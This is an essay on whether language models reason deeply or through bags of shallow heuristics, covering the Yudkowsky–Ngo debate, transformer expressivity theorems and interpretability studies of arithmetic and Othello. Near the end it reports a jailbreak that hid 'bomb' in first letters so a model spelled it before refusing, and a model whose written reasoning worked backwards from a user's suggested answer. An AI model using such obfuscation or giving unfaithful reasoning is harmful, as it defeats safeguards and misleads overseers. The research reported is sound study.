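Yudkowsky compared the steps of science to the pieces of a Lego model, which can't be finished while any piece is missing. Many of the steps are shallow, more are of medium depth, and a few are very deep. Ngo had argued earlier that people would do whatever AI could not. An AI that can do only the shallow steps could therefore speed up human scientists a good deal without being able to replace them. Thinking through nanotechnology made Ngo more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump, but also made him expect a longer wait for it.

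### Ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute

Ngo raised the idea of training a model on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, and said that one step seemed "quite magical" to him. Yudkowsky believed that if such training worked, the system was probably no longer shallow enough to be safe, but he did not say it was impossible. His one reservation about this view was that developers could now buy more shallow cognition than had ever existed on Earth, and were looking for surprising ways to use it.

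He then considered how events might prove him wrong. He was pretty sure that no headline the next day would announce that GPT-4 was writing reasonable, correct science papers. He then asked whether GPT-5 might do so a few years later, with the same design but more layers and more training, and his answer was still largely no.

Finally, Yudkowsky asked whether people in five years' time could use the shallow methods in any way at all to produce such papers. He responded by asking whether the system would be doing it without having "shallowly learned stuff that adds up to deep stuff". He imagined the other side replying that it would, because the system would have stayed shallow and 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute would have turned out to replace one deep thought an hour. He could not absolutely rule this out, but predicting it felt to him like guessing in 2014 that AI would master driving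 before Go. He insisted that such an outcome would still be a surprise, even though he could imagine it.

If shallow learning adds up to something deep, he was right that science needs depth and wrong only about how hard depth is to reach. If the thoughts stay shallow but there are enough of them to do science, he was wrong that science needs depth. The papers would look the same in either case, so correct science papers by 2026 would count against his forecast about scaling without showing which of these two beliefs was mistaken. He also did not say how to measure the depth of a thought, or at what point a long sequence of shallow thoughts, each building on the last, becomes deep.

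Yudkowsky already accepted that simple lookups can together do something purposeful. In the second September conversation, Ngo asked him where in a cat's brain the search for ways to catch a mouse takes place. Yudkowsky replied that much of it might not look like search. When the cat misses a mouse, he said, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and it later looks up the adjusted patterns. Past failures have shaped these lookups to all work towards catching the mouse, though someone who inspected each piece for a plan might not find one.

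Ngo wondered whether scientific discovery depends on flashes of insight from pattern matching that has little to do with the insights' consequences. Yudkowsky replied that the flashes come to people who were looking in non-random places, and that past success and failure had trained their intuition about where to look. Ngo thought this was probably true of human scientists, but possibly only because evolution had done so little to adapt people to science. He contrasted science with sport, for which evolution has adapted people thoroughly, and where a coach can choose what to practise while the player relies almost entirely on trained intuition.

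### Later statements

Soares concluded that one of the two biggest disagreements was over whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and whether the systems people build would acquire it in practice. Ngo gave a fuller answer in March 2022, when Daniel Filan asked him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* whether general intelligence needs real reasoning or only pattern recognition. Ngo said that real reasoning was definitely necessary, but he saw no fundamental difference between it and pattern recognition. As examples of pattern recognition, he said that great scientists think in metaphors and mathematicians picture numbers as objects. He also cited *The Enigma of Reason*, which, in his summary, treats explicit reasoning as matching patterns that have the right kind of justification.

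Ngo thought a system could memorise a set of heuristics for a narrow field, but that long tasks, varied surroundings or a shortage of data called for something that can "get more out of less". Yudkowsky could agree with most of this. Ngo differed in thinking that this kind of reasoning might well develop in networks without a new design.

Yudkowsky's later statements are less definite than the forecasts he made in 2021. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), one of the online answers to readers' questions that accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares guess that GPT-5 is still less general at reasoning than a human child. They think it has plausibly memorised far more patterns than a child uses, and shallower ones, whereas the child has "deeper mental gears". They leave open whether closing the gap would take a little more scale, one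 new algorithm, or four.

*The Shallowness of Current AIs* (2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game. It also describes how KataGo, which played Go better than almost anyone, lost to a predictable series of moves that exploited a blind spot. Two years later, engineers still could not make it robust. If Go was shallower than people expected, a program that had mastered it shallowly would be expected to fail this way. But Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the gold medals that AI systems had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and say it isn't clear how long the shallowness will last.

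They also acknowledge, in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, that language models are no longer limited to a single pass, because they can write long chains of thought. This partly provides the adjustable depth of search that Yudkowsky had found missing from GPT-3. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* the two writers say that they have no formal definition of general intelligence and are not satisfied with lacking one.

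### What each view allowed and forbade

Yudkowsky thought a civilisation with perfect knowledge could build almost any mind it wanted, but his forecasts were about what people would build first, using methods like today's. He told Ngo that his model ruled out something that Ngo's did not. Ngo partly agreed, describing his own view as a broad range of possibilities in which Yudkowsky was wrong.

- Superhuman theorem proving by wide memory and deep search: Yudkowsky allowed it, and Ngo predicted that shallow methods could do mathematics.
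- A model that debates a professor using arguments it has read: both allowed it, and Yudkowsky thought it would show no talent for science.
- General intelligence from adding layers to GPT-3: Yudkowsky thought it unlikely. Ngo did not predict it, but he expected no further change of method as large as the rise of deep learning.
- Correct science papers from GPT-4 or GPT-5: Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write them and nearly as doubtful about GPT-5. Ngo made no forecast about papers, but thought GPT-4 might well say more sensible things about advanced science than a village idiot could.
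- Narrow AI that overtakes the weakest human researchers and then stalls below the best: this would have surprised Ngo. Yudkowsky expected narrow AI to stall before it overtook anyone.
- Nanotechnology invented by shallow thought alone: Yudkowsky could imagine it but would have been astonished. Ngo did not exclude it, though he found the case for depth fairly persuasive.

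## Can simple pieces add up to general reasoning in principle?

How simple pieces work together mostly determines what they can do in principle. The simplest case is a machine whose pieces do not work together at all.

### Storing every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always makes sense. They write that side as Block's Aunt Bertha might answer, so that its replies are consistent. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After each later remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

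Block imagined a machine that would give a sensible reply to anything. He thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block considered the objection that the machine would have to store too many conversations to exist. The objection assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and that some version might even be physically possible. Logical possibility may be enough to refute a definition, but the size of the table matters for language models because they are machines people have built.

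The computer scientist Hector Levesque quantified the problem of size in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagined a person in a room who cannot add and must use a book to find the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has a chapter for every possible first number, a section in each chapter for every possible second number, and so on down twenty levels to the sum. The experts in *Artificial Addition* who type in sums one at a time are in effect writing this book. It needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. A partial table doesn't help, since one with 10²⁰ entries would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

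The same count applies to language models. Two random 100-digit numbers, like those Bie and colleagues used in their tests, also come from 10²⁰⁰ possible pairs. A model that adds even a few such pairs correctly can't be looking up the whole sums.

Levesque's Book B is a pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for using it. He argued that a person who memorised it would really have learned to add, even without knowing that the procedure was called addition. He said the same of Book C, whose user adds the twenty numbers one at a time with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The size of the table therefore doesn't determine whether someone has learned to add. Levesque counted the procedures in Books B and C as addition because they extend to longer lists with hardly any change, whereas Book A has no procedure to extend.

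He also claimed that any method that gets all these sums right without an impossible table must break the numbers into parts and combine partial answers, and that it would count as addition however bizarre it looked. Such a method can consist entirely of weak rules. Suppose eleven rules each give the remainder when the sum is divided by a different one of the first eleven primes, from 2 to 31. No single remainder shows how large the sum is, but together they identify exactly one number below 200,560,490,130. That is enough for twenty ten-digit numbers, which add up to at most 199,999,999,980. With a twenty-first number, two different sums could leave the same remainders, so the method would need a twelfth prime.

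### One kind of gate

Computers are the best evidence that simple pieces can do a great deal. A logic gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise, so it is effectively a lookup table with four entries.

NAND gates are enough to build every other kind of logic gate. Feeding the same bit into both inputs reverses that bit. Reversing the output of a NAND gate gives AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and reversing both inputs instead gives OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Nine NAND gates can add one column of two binary numbers, including the carry. A row of 64 such groups, 576 gates in all, adds any two 64-digit binary numbers. A lookup table for the same task would need 2¹²⁸ entries. Gates wired in a loop can also store a bit. Engineers built the Apollo Guidance Computer's logic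 from a single kind of gate, NOR.

If a computer can reason generally, so can the right arrangement of two-input logic gates, each of which is a four-entry lookup table. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that shallow heuristics can combine into general reasoning, because the same is true of every program, good or bad, and all the difficulty is in finding the right arrangement. Gates also differ from heuristics in that a working gate always gives the correct output.

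### Fewer layers than steps

A transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but it isn't limited to that many steps of an ordinary calculation. One example is finding the parity of eight bits, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. The parity of 10110100 is 0 because it has four ones. This can be found by going from left to right and combining the running result with the next bit, where equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1. That takes seven operations, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

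The other way is to combine neighbouring pairs of bits in parallel. The four pairs 10, 11, 01 and 00 give 1, 0, 1 and 0. Pairing those results gives 1 and 1, and combining these gives 0. This still takes seven operations, but they fit into three layers. For a thousand bits, the first method needs 999 steps in a row and the second needs ten layers.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) extended this to all finite automata, which are machines that have a limited number of states and change state by a fixed rule at each input. A lift with three floors is an example. Each instruction can be written as a small table that lists where the lift ends up from each floor. "Up" takes floor 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and leaves a lift on 3 where it is. "Down" takes 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, and leaves a lift on 1 where it is. These two tables can be combined without knowing the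 starting floor, and the result, "up, then down", is a table that takes 1 to 1, 2 to 2 and 3 to 2. Tables can be combined in pairs just as bits can, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of instructions.

Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts. Some are even shallower. For example, a single transformer layer can compute parity. It counts all the ones at once using attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on others, and then checks whether the count is even.

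Shallow transformers trained in the ordinary way on a wide range of automata learned shortcuts that worked well on inputs like those in training but poorly on others, including longer ones. With parity, for example, a network that has learned which counts up to 40 are even may have learned nothing about 41. Training the networks to write down each state as they went led them to learn the step-by-step method instead.

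A shortcut is shallow in that it has few layers, but it isn't necessarily shallow in Yudkowsky's sense. The tree for parity is as exact as the step-by-step method and depends just as much on what parity is. The learned shortcuts that failed on longer inputs are closer to what he means.

### Where a single pass runs out

Some calculations seem to have no shortcut that fits into a fixed number of layers. One example is finding a ball under one of five cups after a long list of shuffles. A model can combine the shuffles in pairs, but then the number of layers has to grow with the list. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about this limit. The usual proof replaces every part of every layer with a small group of logic gates. Because the number of layers is the same for every input, the longest path through the gates also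 stays the same length. These circuits can still add and multiply numbers of any length if they have more gates for longer numbers, so fixed depth alone doesn't explain why a model gets a long sum wrong.

Most computer scientists believe that no such circuit can follow the cups through lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether these circuits can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the limit is firmer for networks that store each number with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. These networks cannot even compute parity in one pass once the input is long enough, because a count of the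 ones eventually becomes too large to store exactly. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model would fail.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do calculations too long for its fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out any logic circuit with T gates by writing T steps. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the network applies the gate. Each output then goes back into the first layer as input, so the calculation can continue for as long as the model keeps writing.

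They also trained small transformers to combine shuffles of five objects. The transformers did well when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. Transformers that learned to output the same intermediate results without reading them back did not solve the task either, which suggests that the written steps did more than give the network extra material to learn from.

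How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for a slightly idealised transformer:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which means about ten steps for a thousand tokens, the transformer gains little or nothing. They knew of no specific problem where so few steps would help.
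- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can run any finite automaton, including the one that follows the cups.
- If it grows with the square of the length, the transformer can also decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

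The fixed power in the last result can still allow an enormous number of steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal considered so many passes through a large model impractical. Transformers can also get more steps without writing, by running the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results showing that such transformers can do at least as much with a given number of repetitions as with the same number of written steps.

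These theorems show what written steps make possible, but not whether a model in practice reasons through the steps it writes. The proofs differ in how much they assume. Li and colleagues store the circuit's wiring in the network in advance and allow a different network for each input length, which gives a separate solution for each length rather than one general algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is closer to a general algorithm because a single transformer simulates the program at every length, though its numbers need slightly more digits as the text grows.

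### Learning from worked steps

In the results so far, somebody had to design the network. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, asked what a very simple model could learn. His linear predictor gives each earlier token a weight, adds up the weights and picks the next token according to the total, with no hidden layers.

Such a predictor can't compute in one step whether two bits differ. Each bit alone would have to push the total over the threshold, so both together would push it further over, when the answer should be 0. But it can do this in two steps, first writing a 1 if the bits add up to at least 2. It then adds the two bits, subtracts twice the token it just wrote, and writes a 1 if the result is at least 1. For the bits 1 and 1, it first writes 1, then gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and correctly answers 0.

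Each step of this kind acts as a logic gate, and enough of these gates can compute anything a computer can. Malach proved that a linear predictor can efficiently learn to compute any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if its training data include the intermediate steps. Under standard assumptions, no method can efficiently learn all such functions from inputs and final answers alone. The intermediate steps help because the learner only has to master one easy prediction at a time.

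Malach also tested a far simpler network than a transformer, with no attention. He trained it on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers, and it got 96.9 per cent of new ones exactly right. He quotes a figure of 5.3 per cent for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The small network had seen the multiplication method spelled out in great detail, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of worked steps than of the relative merits of the two designs.

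This result helps the patterns side a good deal because it means no single step has to be deep. Malach concluded that if any program can achieve general intelligence, simple next-token predictors could in theory achieve it too, given the right data. But those data would have to contain the program's intermediate steps. People can write out the steps for multiplication because they already know the algorithm, but nobody can do that for inventing nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's example of a problem that needs deep thought. Unless the data already contain the deep reasoning, the learner has to find the steps some other way, such as through reinforcement learning.

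### Errors in long chains

Heuristics are sometimes wrong, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. On this argument, a system built from heuristics can do well on short problems and still be useless on long ones.

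Merrill and Sabharwal cite a consistent result from 2023, when Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on problems that needed longer chains of dependent calculations. This doesn't establish the cause, because longer chains may also have required more consecutive computation than the model was doing.

Errors compound over a long chain of steps, but small improvements in the reliability of each step greatly increase the chance of completing the chain. A 99 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps requires each step to fail no more than once in 10,000 times. The acceptable failure rate falls in proportion to the length of the chain, so the same chance of getting through 1,000 steps requires each step to fail no more than once in 100,000 times.

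A system can also correct its errors. Suppose it attempts each step three times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37 per cent to about 97 per cent. John von Neumann proved in the 1950s that a machine can compute reliably with parts that fail at random, as long as they fail rarely enough and independently.

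Voting helps less when mistakes are not independent. If half of them occur on steps that the model gets wrong at every attempt, voting raises the chance of success from 37 per cent to only about 60, and if all of them do, the chance stays at 37 per cent. The gain therefore depends on why the steps fail. If a model has the right method but occasionally slips in applying it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro largely seemed to when it dropped carries, another attempt will probably be right. If it relies on a heuristic that doesn't cover the case, it will tend to repeat the same mistake, and voting will do little to correct it.

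A check that works differently from the original step can catch such mistakes. In the first section's example of 36 + 59, the estimate and the last-digit rule fail in different ways, so each catches some of the other's errors. A formal proof checker does better because it rejects every invalid step. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent failures, and retries the steps the checker rejects, it needs about 101 attempts on average to complete 100 steps. However, if none of the system's rules ever finds the right step, the checker will reject every attempt.

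### A combination that exists and one that training finds

These results about what networks can compute prove that a suitable combination of simple pieces exists, but not that training will find it. For example, suppose the answer is the parity of some of the input bits, and the learner isn't told which ones. A very small network can compute the answer once its weights pick out the right bits. But with n bits there are 2ⁿ possible selections, and a selection that is wrong by even one bit does no better than guessing on random inputs. Malach cites proofs that variants of gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, need exponentially many steps in n to learn the problem from inputs and answers alone. The problem becomes easy to learn when the training data includes a few intermediate results.

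Training sometimes works better than theory would suggest. The proof that many automata have shortcuts of fixed depth doesn't show how to find them, and related search problems are very hard in the worst case. Yet the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained learned shortcuts, and the researchers could not explain why. Kolaitis and Sengupta still describe connecting the theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

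Yudkowsky could accept all of these theorems, since he doubted whether training could reach the right patterns with GPT-3's design. The theorems do bear on part of that doubt, because they show that more training cannot remove the limit on a design that answers in a single pass. The same design can get past that limit by writing down its steps.

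## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers can read every weight of a trained network and try to work out which arrangement of simple pieces training has produced. They look for the circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular computation, and alter it to see what changes. Suppose a model correctly answers 36 + 59. Researchers record the value of every neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) for this sum and for 21 + 17. They then run 36 + 59 again but give one component the value it had for 21 + 17. If the answer shifts from 95 towards 38, the model uses that component to add. Researchers can also ablate a component, which means replacing its value with its average over many sums to remove what it contributed to this one. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, Anthropic (2025) first breaks a model's activity down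 into features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, and then traces how the features affect one another.

### A network that stops memorising

The best-understood case is a small network that adds numbers on a clock. On an ordinary clock 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

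The network learned a method that resembles turning the hand of a dial with 113 divisions. The hand moves a fixed number of divisions for each unit, for example 14. To add two numbers, the network turns the hand by the right amount for each, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum of two angles. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between the hand and that answer's place on the dial.

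On the dial whose hand moves 14 divisions per unit, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 divisions is almost a full turn. The network separates such answers by adding the scores from five dials, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 divisions per unit. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is too large by 8 scores about 1.4.

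When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. They also replaced the network's output with the formula for the five frequencies, and the error on new sums fell by about 80 per cent.

The apparently sudden change was gradual inside the network. The network first memorised the training sums, then slowly built the dials while the memorised answers were still in place. Accuracy on new sums jumped only after weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training, had removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards small weights, the network did not grok.

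*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra sum, whereas the generalising circuit needs the same weights however many sums it handles. With enough training data, the generalising circuit needs smaller weights than the memorising one, so weight decay favours it. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that one set of shared patterns can be easier to arrive at than a separate solution to every problem.

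It is uncertain how far the example applies to language models, which see most of their training text once or a few times rather than thousands of times. The clock problem also has a fixed size, and the network cannot take 113 or any larger number as input. Its method is exact for every input it can take, but it isn't a general algorithm for addition.

### Weak clues that add up to an exact answer

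Other networks trained on the same problem seemed to work differently. The dial method, called Clock, adds the two numbers' angles, but some networks used a method called Pizza, which averages the numbers' positions on the circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure. They trained transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers, to add on clocks of many sizes.

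In these networks, a neuron responds when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers. On the dial that moves 14 divisions per unit, for instance, the group might include 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66, which all put the hand in nearly the same place. One neuron therefore leaves dozens of possible answers, and the network outputs the number that is consistent with all the dials.

The exact version of this method is the Chinese remainder theorem, which gave the sum of Levesque's twenty numbers from its remainders after division by eleven primes. A 91-hour clock splits exactly into a 7-hour and a 13-hour clock. A 113-hour clock doesn't split because 113 is prime, so the network uses approximate groups instead. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of dials needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and the networks they trained matched this.

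In the standard example of a network that learned an algorithm, each neuron is no stronger than a heuristic. Together the neurons produce exact answers because they form regular groups that fit together. Someone who looked at only a few neurons could reasonably describe them as a collection of rough rules.

Regularity can also be hard to see. Networks grok multiplication on a clock too, but their method there looked much messier, with almost every frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order. On a seven-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: the second power is 2, the third is 6 and the fifth is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth power of 3 is 5, which is correct because 12 − 7 = 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the networks use only a few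 frequencies, because they multiply by adding exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic structure in an image-generating network that learned to add with pictures of numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and the mechanisms researchers have found in them are less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues traced all four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". They used only numbers that fit into one token, which in Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000. The circuit they found in that model accounted for 96 per cent of its performance on these problems, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to get the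 answers right.

One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and the model answers 158 because that number gets the largest combined increase. A program compared the problems that activate each neuron with those a simple rule would cover, and matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

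Removing all the neurons that implemented one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could still solve some of the covered problems because each answer depends on several types of rule. When the model made mistakes, the applicable neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer. A shortage of rules did not cause these mistakes, since the problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right.

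Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the model switched methods during training, as the clock network did. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The rules built up gradually, and at every stage removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. If the model ever relied on a different method, it did so before it could do arithmetic well.

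### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They tested every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix. The number's position along a line gives its size, and its positions on four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. They argue that the models add by turning these circles, much as the clock network does.

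On the circle that repeats every 10 units, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees, the same place as 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees, the same place as 9. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 units, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

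To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then inserted the helix for the original number. This restored the original answer about 86 per cent as well as inserting the model's real activity did. They also traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the sum. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the answer, and the later layers turn it into a token.

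The researchers could not isolate how the model combines two helices into one. They suspect it uses trigonometric formulas, but say the Clock method may be one of several a model uses together. The helix mattered less to the answer in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

### One mechanism under three names?

The third account of addition comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who described their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. The model added 36 and 59 using one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. On the rough path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path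 lookup tables.

The three accounts have a lot in common. A neuron that responds to one stretch of the 100-unit circle responds to a range of results, which is one of Nikankin's types of heuristic. One that responds to a stretch of the 10-unit circle responds to certain last digits, and the 2-unit circle separates odd numbers from even ones. Plotting which sums activate these neurons would show a bag of heuristics, even if all the neurons drew on the same helix. Claude's two paths also fit, since an imprecise reading of the 100-unit circle would give a sum near 92 and a precise reading of the 10-unit circle would give a last digit of 5.

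The accounts differ on how the model produces the sum. A lookup table stores the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, whereas a rotation calculates it and would work just as well for a pair of digits that never appeared in training. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step. The helix also did less well outside addition. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, a general statistical summary of the model's activity captured more of what mattered than the helix did. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied all four arithmetic operations, think periodic features are only part of the mechanism.

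The three accounts of addition probably describe similar mechanisms at different levels: how a model represents numbers, what its neurons respond to, and how information flows between them. But Claude is a different model from the others, so confirming this would require applying all three methods to one model.

All three studies also used short numbers. Llama3-8B reads 226 as a single token, so it effectively uses a number system with about a thousand digits. Column addition in that system would need 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 million digit facts, compared with 200 in ours. The network may use a bag of heuristics to fit such a large table into a few thousand neurons. These studies did not test whether it then applies the table column by column to longer numbers, which would distinguish a general algorithm from a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read one digit at a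 time may work differently.

### Reusing a table

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its small addition table in many contexts, as column addition reuses the same digit facts. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and was due to last about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, and adding 36 to it gives a publication year ending in 5. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

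The model can also use an intermediate result without writing it out. When the input is (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. But other features indicate that a multiplication follows, so the model multiplies the 9 by 3 and writes 27. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model recognises that a citation or a list of observations calls for addition. The model must recognise this before any table is useful, and this step may account for most of the generality.

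In another example from the same study, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked the model to put those letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word correctly, but separate operations had each supplied a letter, and no feature inside the model had represented a bomb. Features for a dangerous request became active enough to make it refuse only after it had written the word and started to answer.

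On a medical question, by contrast, a single intermediate concept connected the symptoms to the model's answer. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and asked for one further symptom to check. The description activated features for pre-eclampsia, a disorder the prompt did not mention, and these led the model to suggest visual disturbances. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which would suggest a gallbladder or bile duct problem. They add that many other heuristics seem to operate alongside such intermediate steps.

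Researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with its internal computation. Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 internally, as its written reasoning said. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute internally, and given a suggested answer by the user, it worked backwards from that answer to a step that would produce it. A chain of thought can therefore look like a general procedure when the model is computing something else.

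### A board made of rules

In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from randomly played games. The network received only the names of squares, such as C3 and D5, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. The probes could identify what was on each square. When the researchers edited the activity to change the board that the probes read, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda summarised the result by saying that the network had learned to compute the full board state without anyone training it to. He also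 found that much simpler probes could read the board if they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network computes the state of the board. The network appeared to use many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule makes the network more likely to classify B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The network appeared to choose legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. The researchers searched three of the later layers and, for three quarters of these patterns, found a neuron that detected the pattern almost without error. They could not rule out that the network had also learned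 a concise algorithm, but their best guess was that it had not.

The two readings of the network are compatible. The probes show that it tracks the board, and the later study shows that it does so with local rules. A model of the world can be made of heuristics, and this one makes mistakes that a short Othello program would not.

The network's architecture may rule out a better method. An ordinary program updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row, but this network has only eight layers. A layer that works out the board after one move cannot use that result to work out the board after the next, because in a transformer only later layers can use a layer's output.

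One reader of the study added that even a short program becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If all the checks ran at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. Researchers have not yet agreed on a criterion for deciding whether the Othello network's rules count as an algorithm.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

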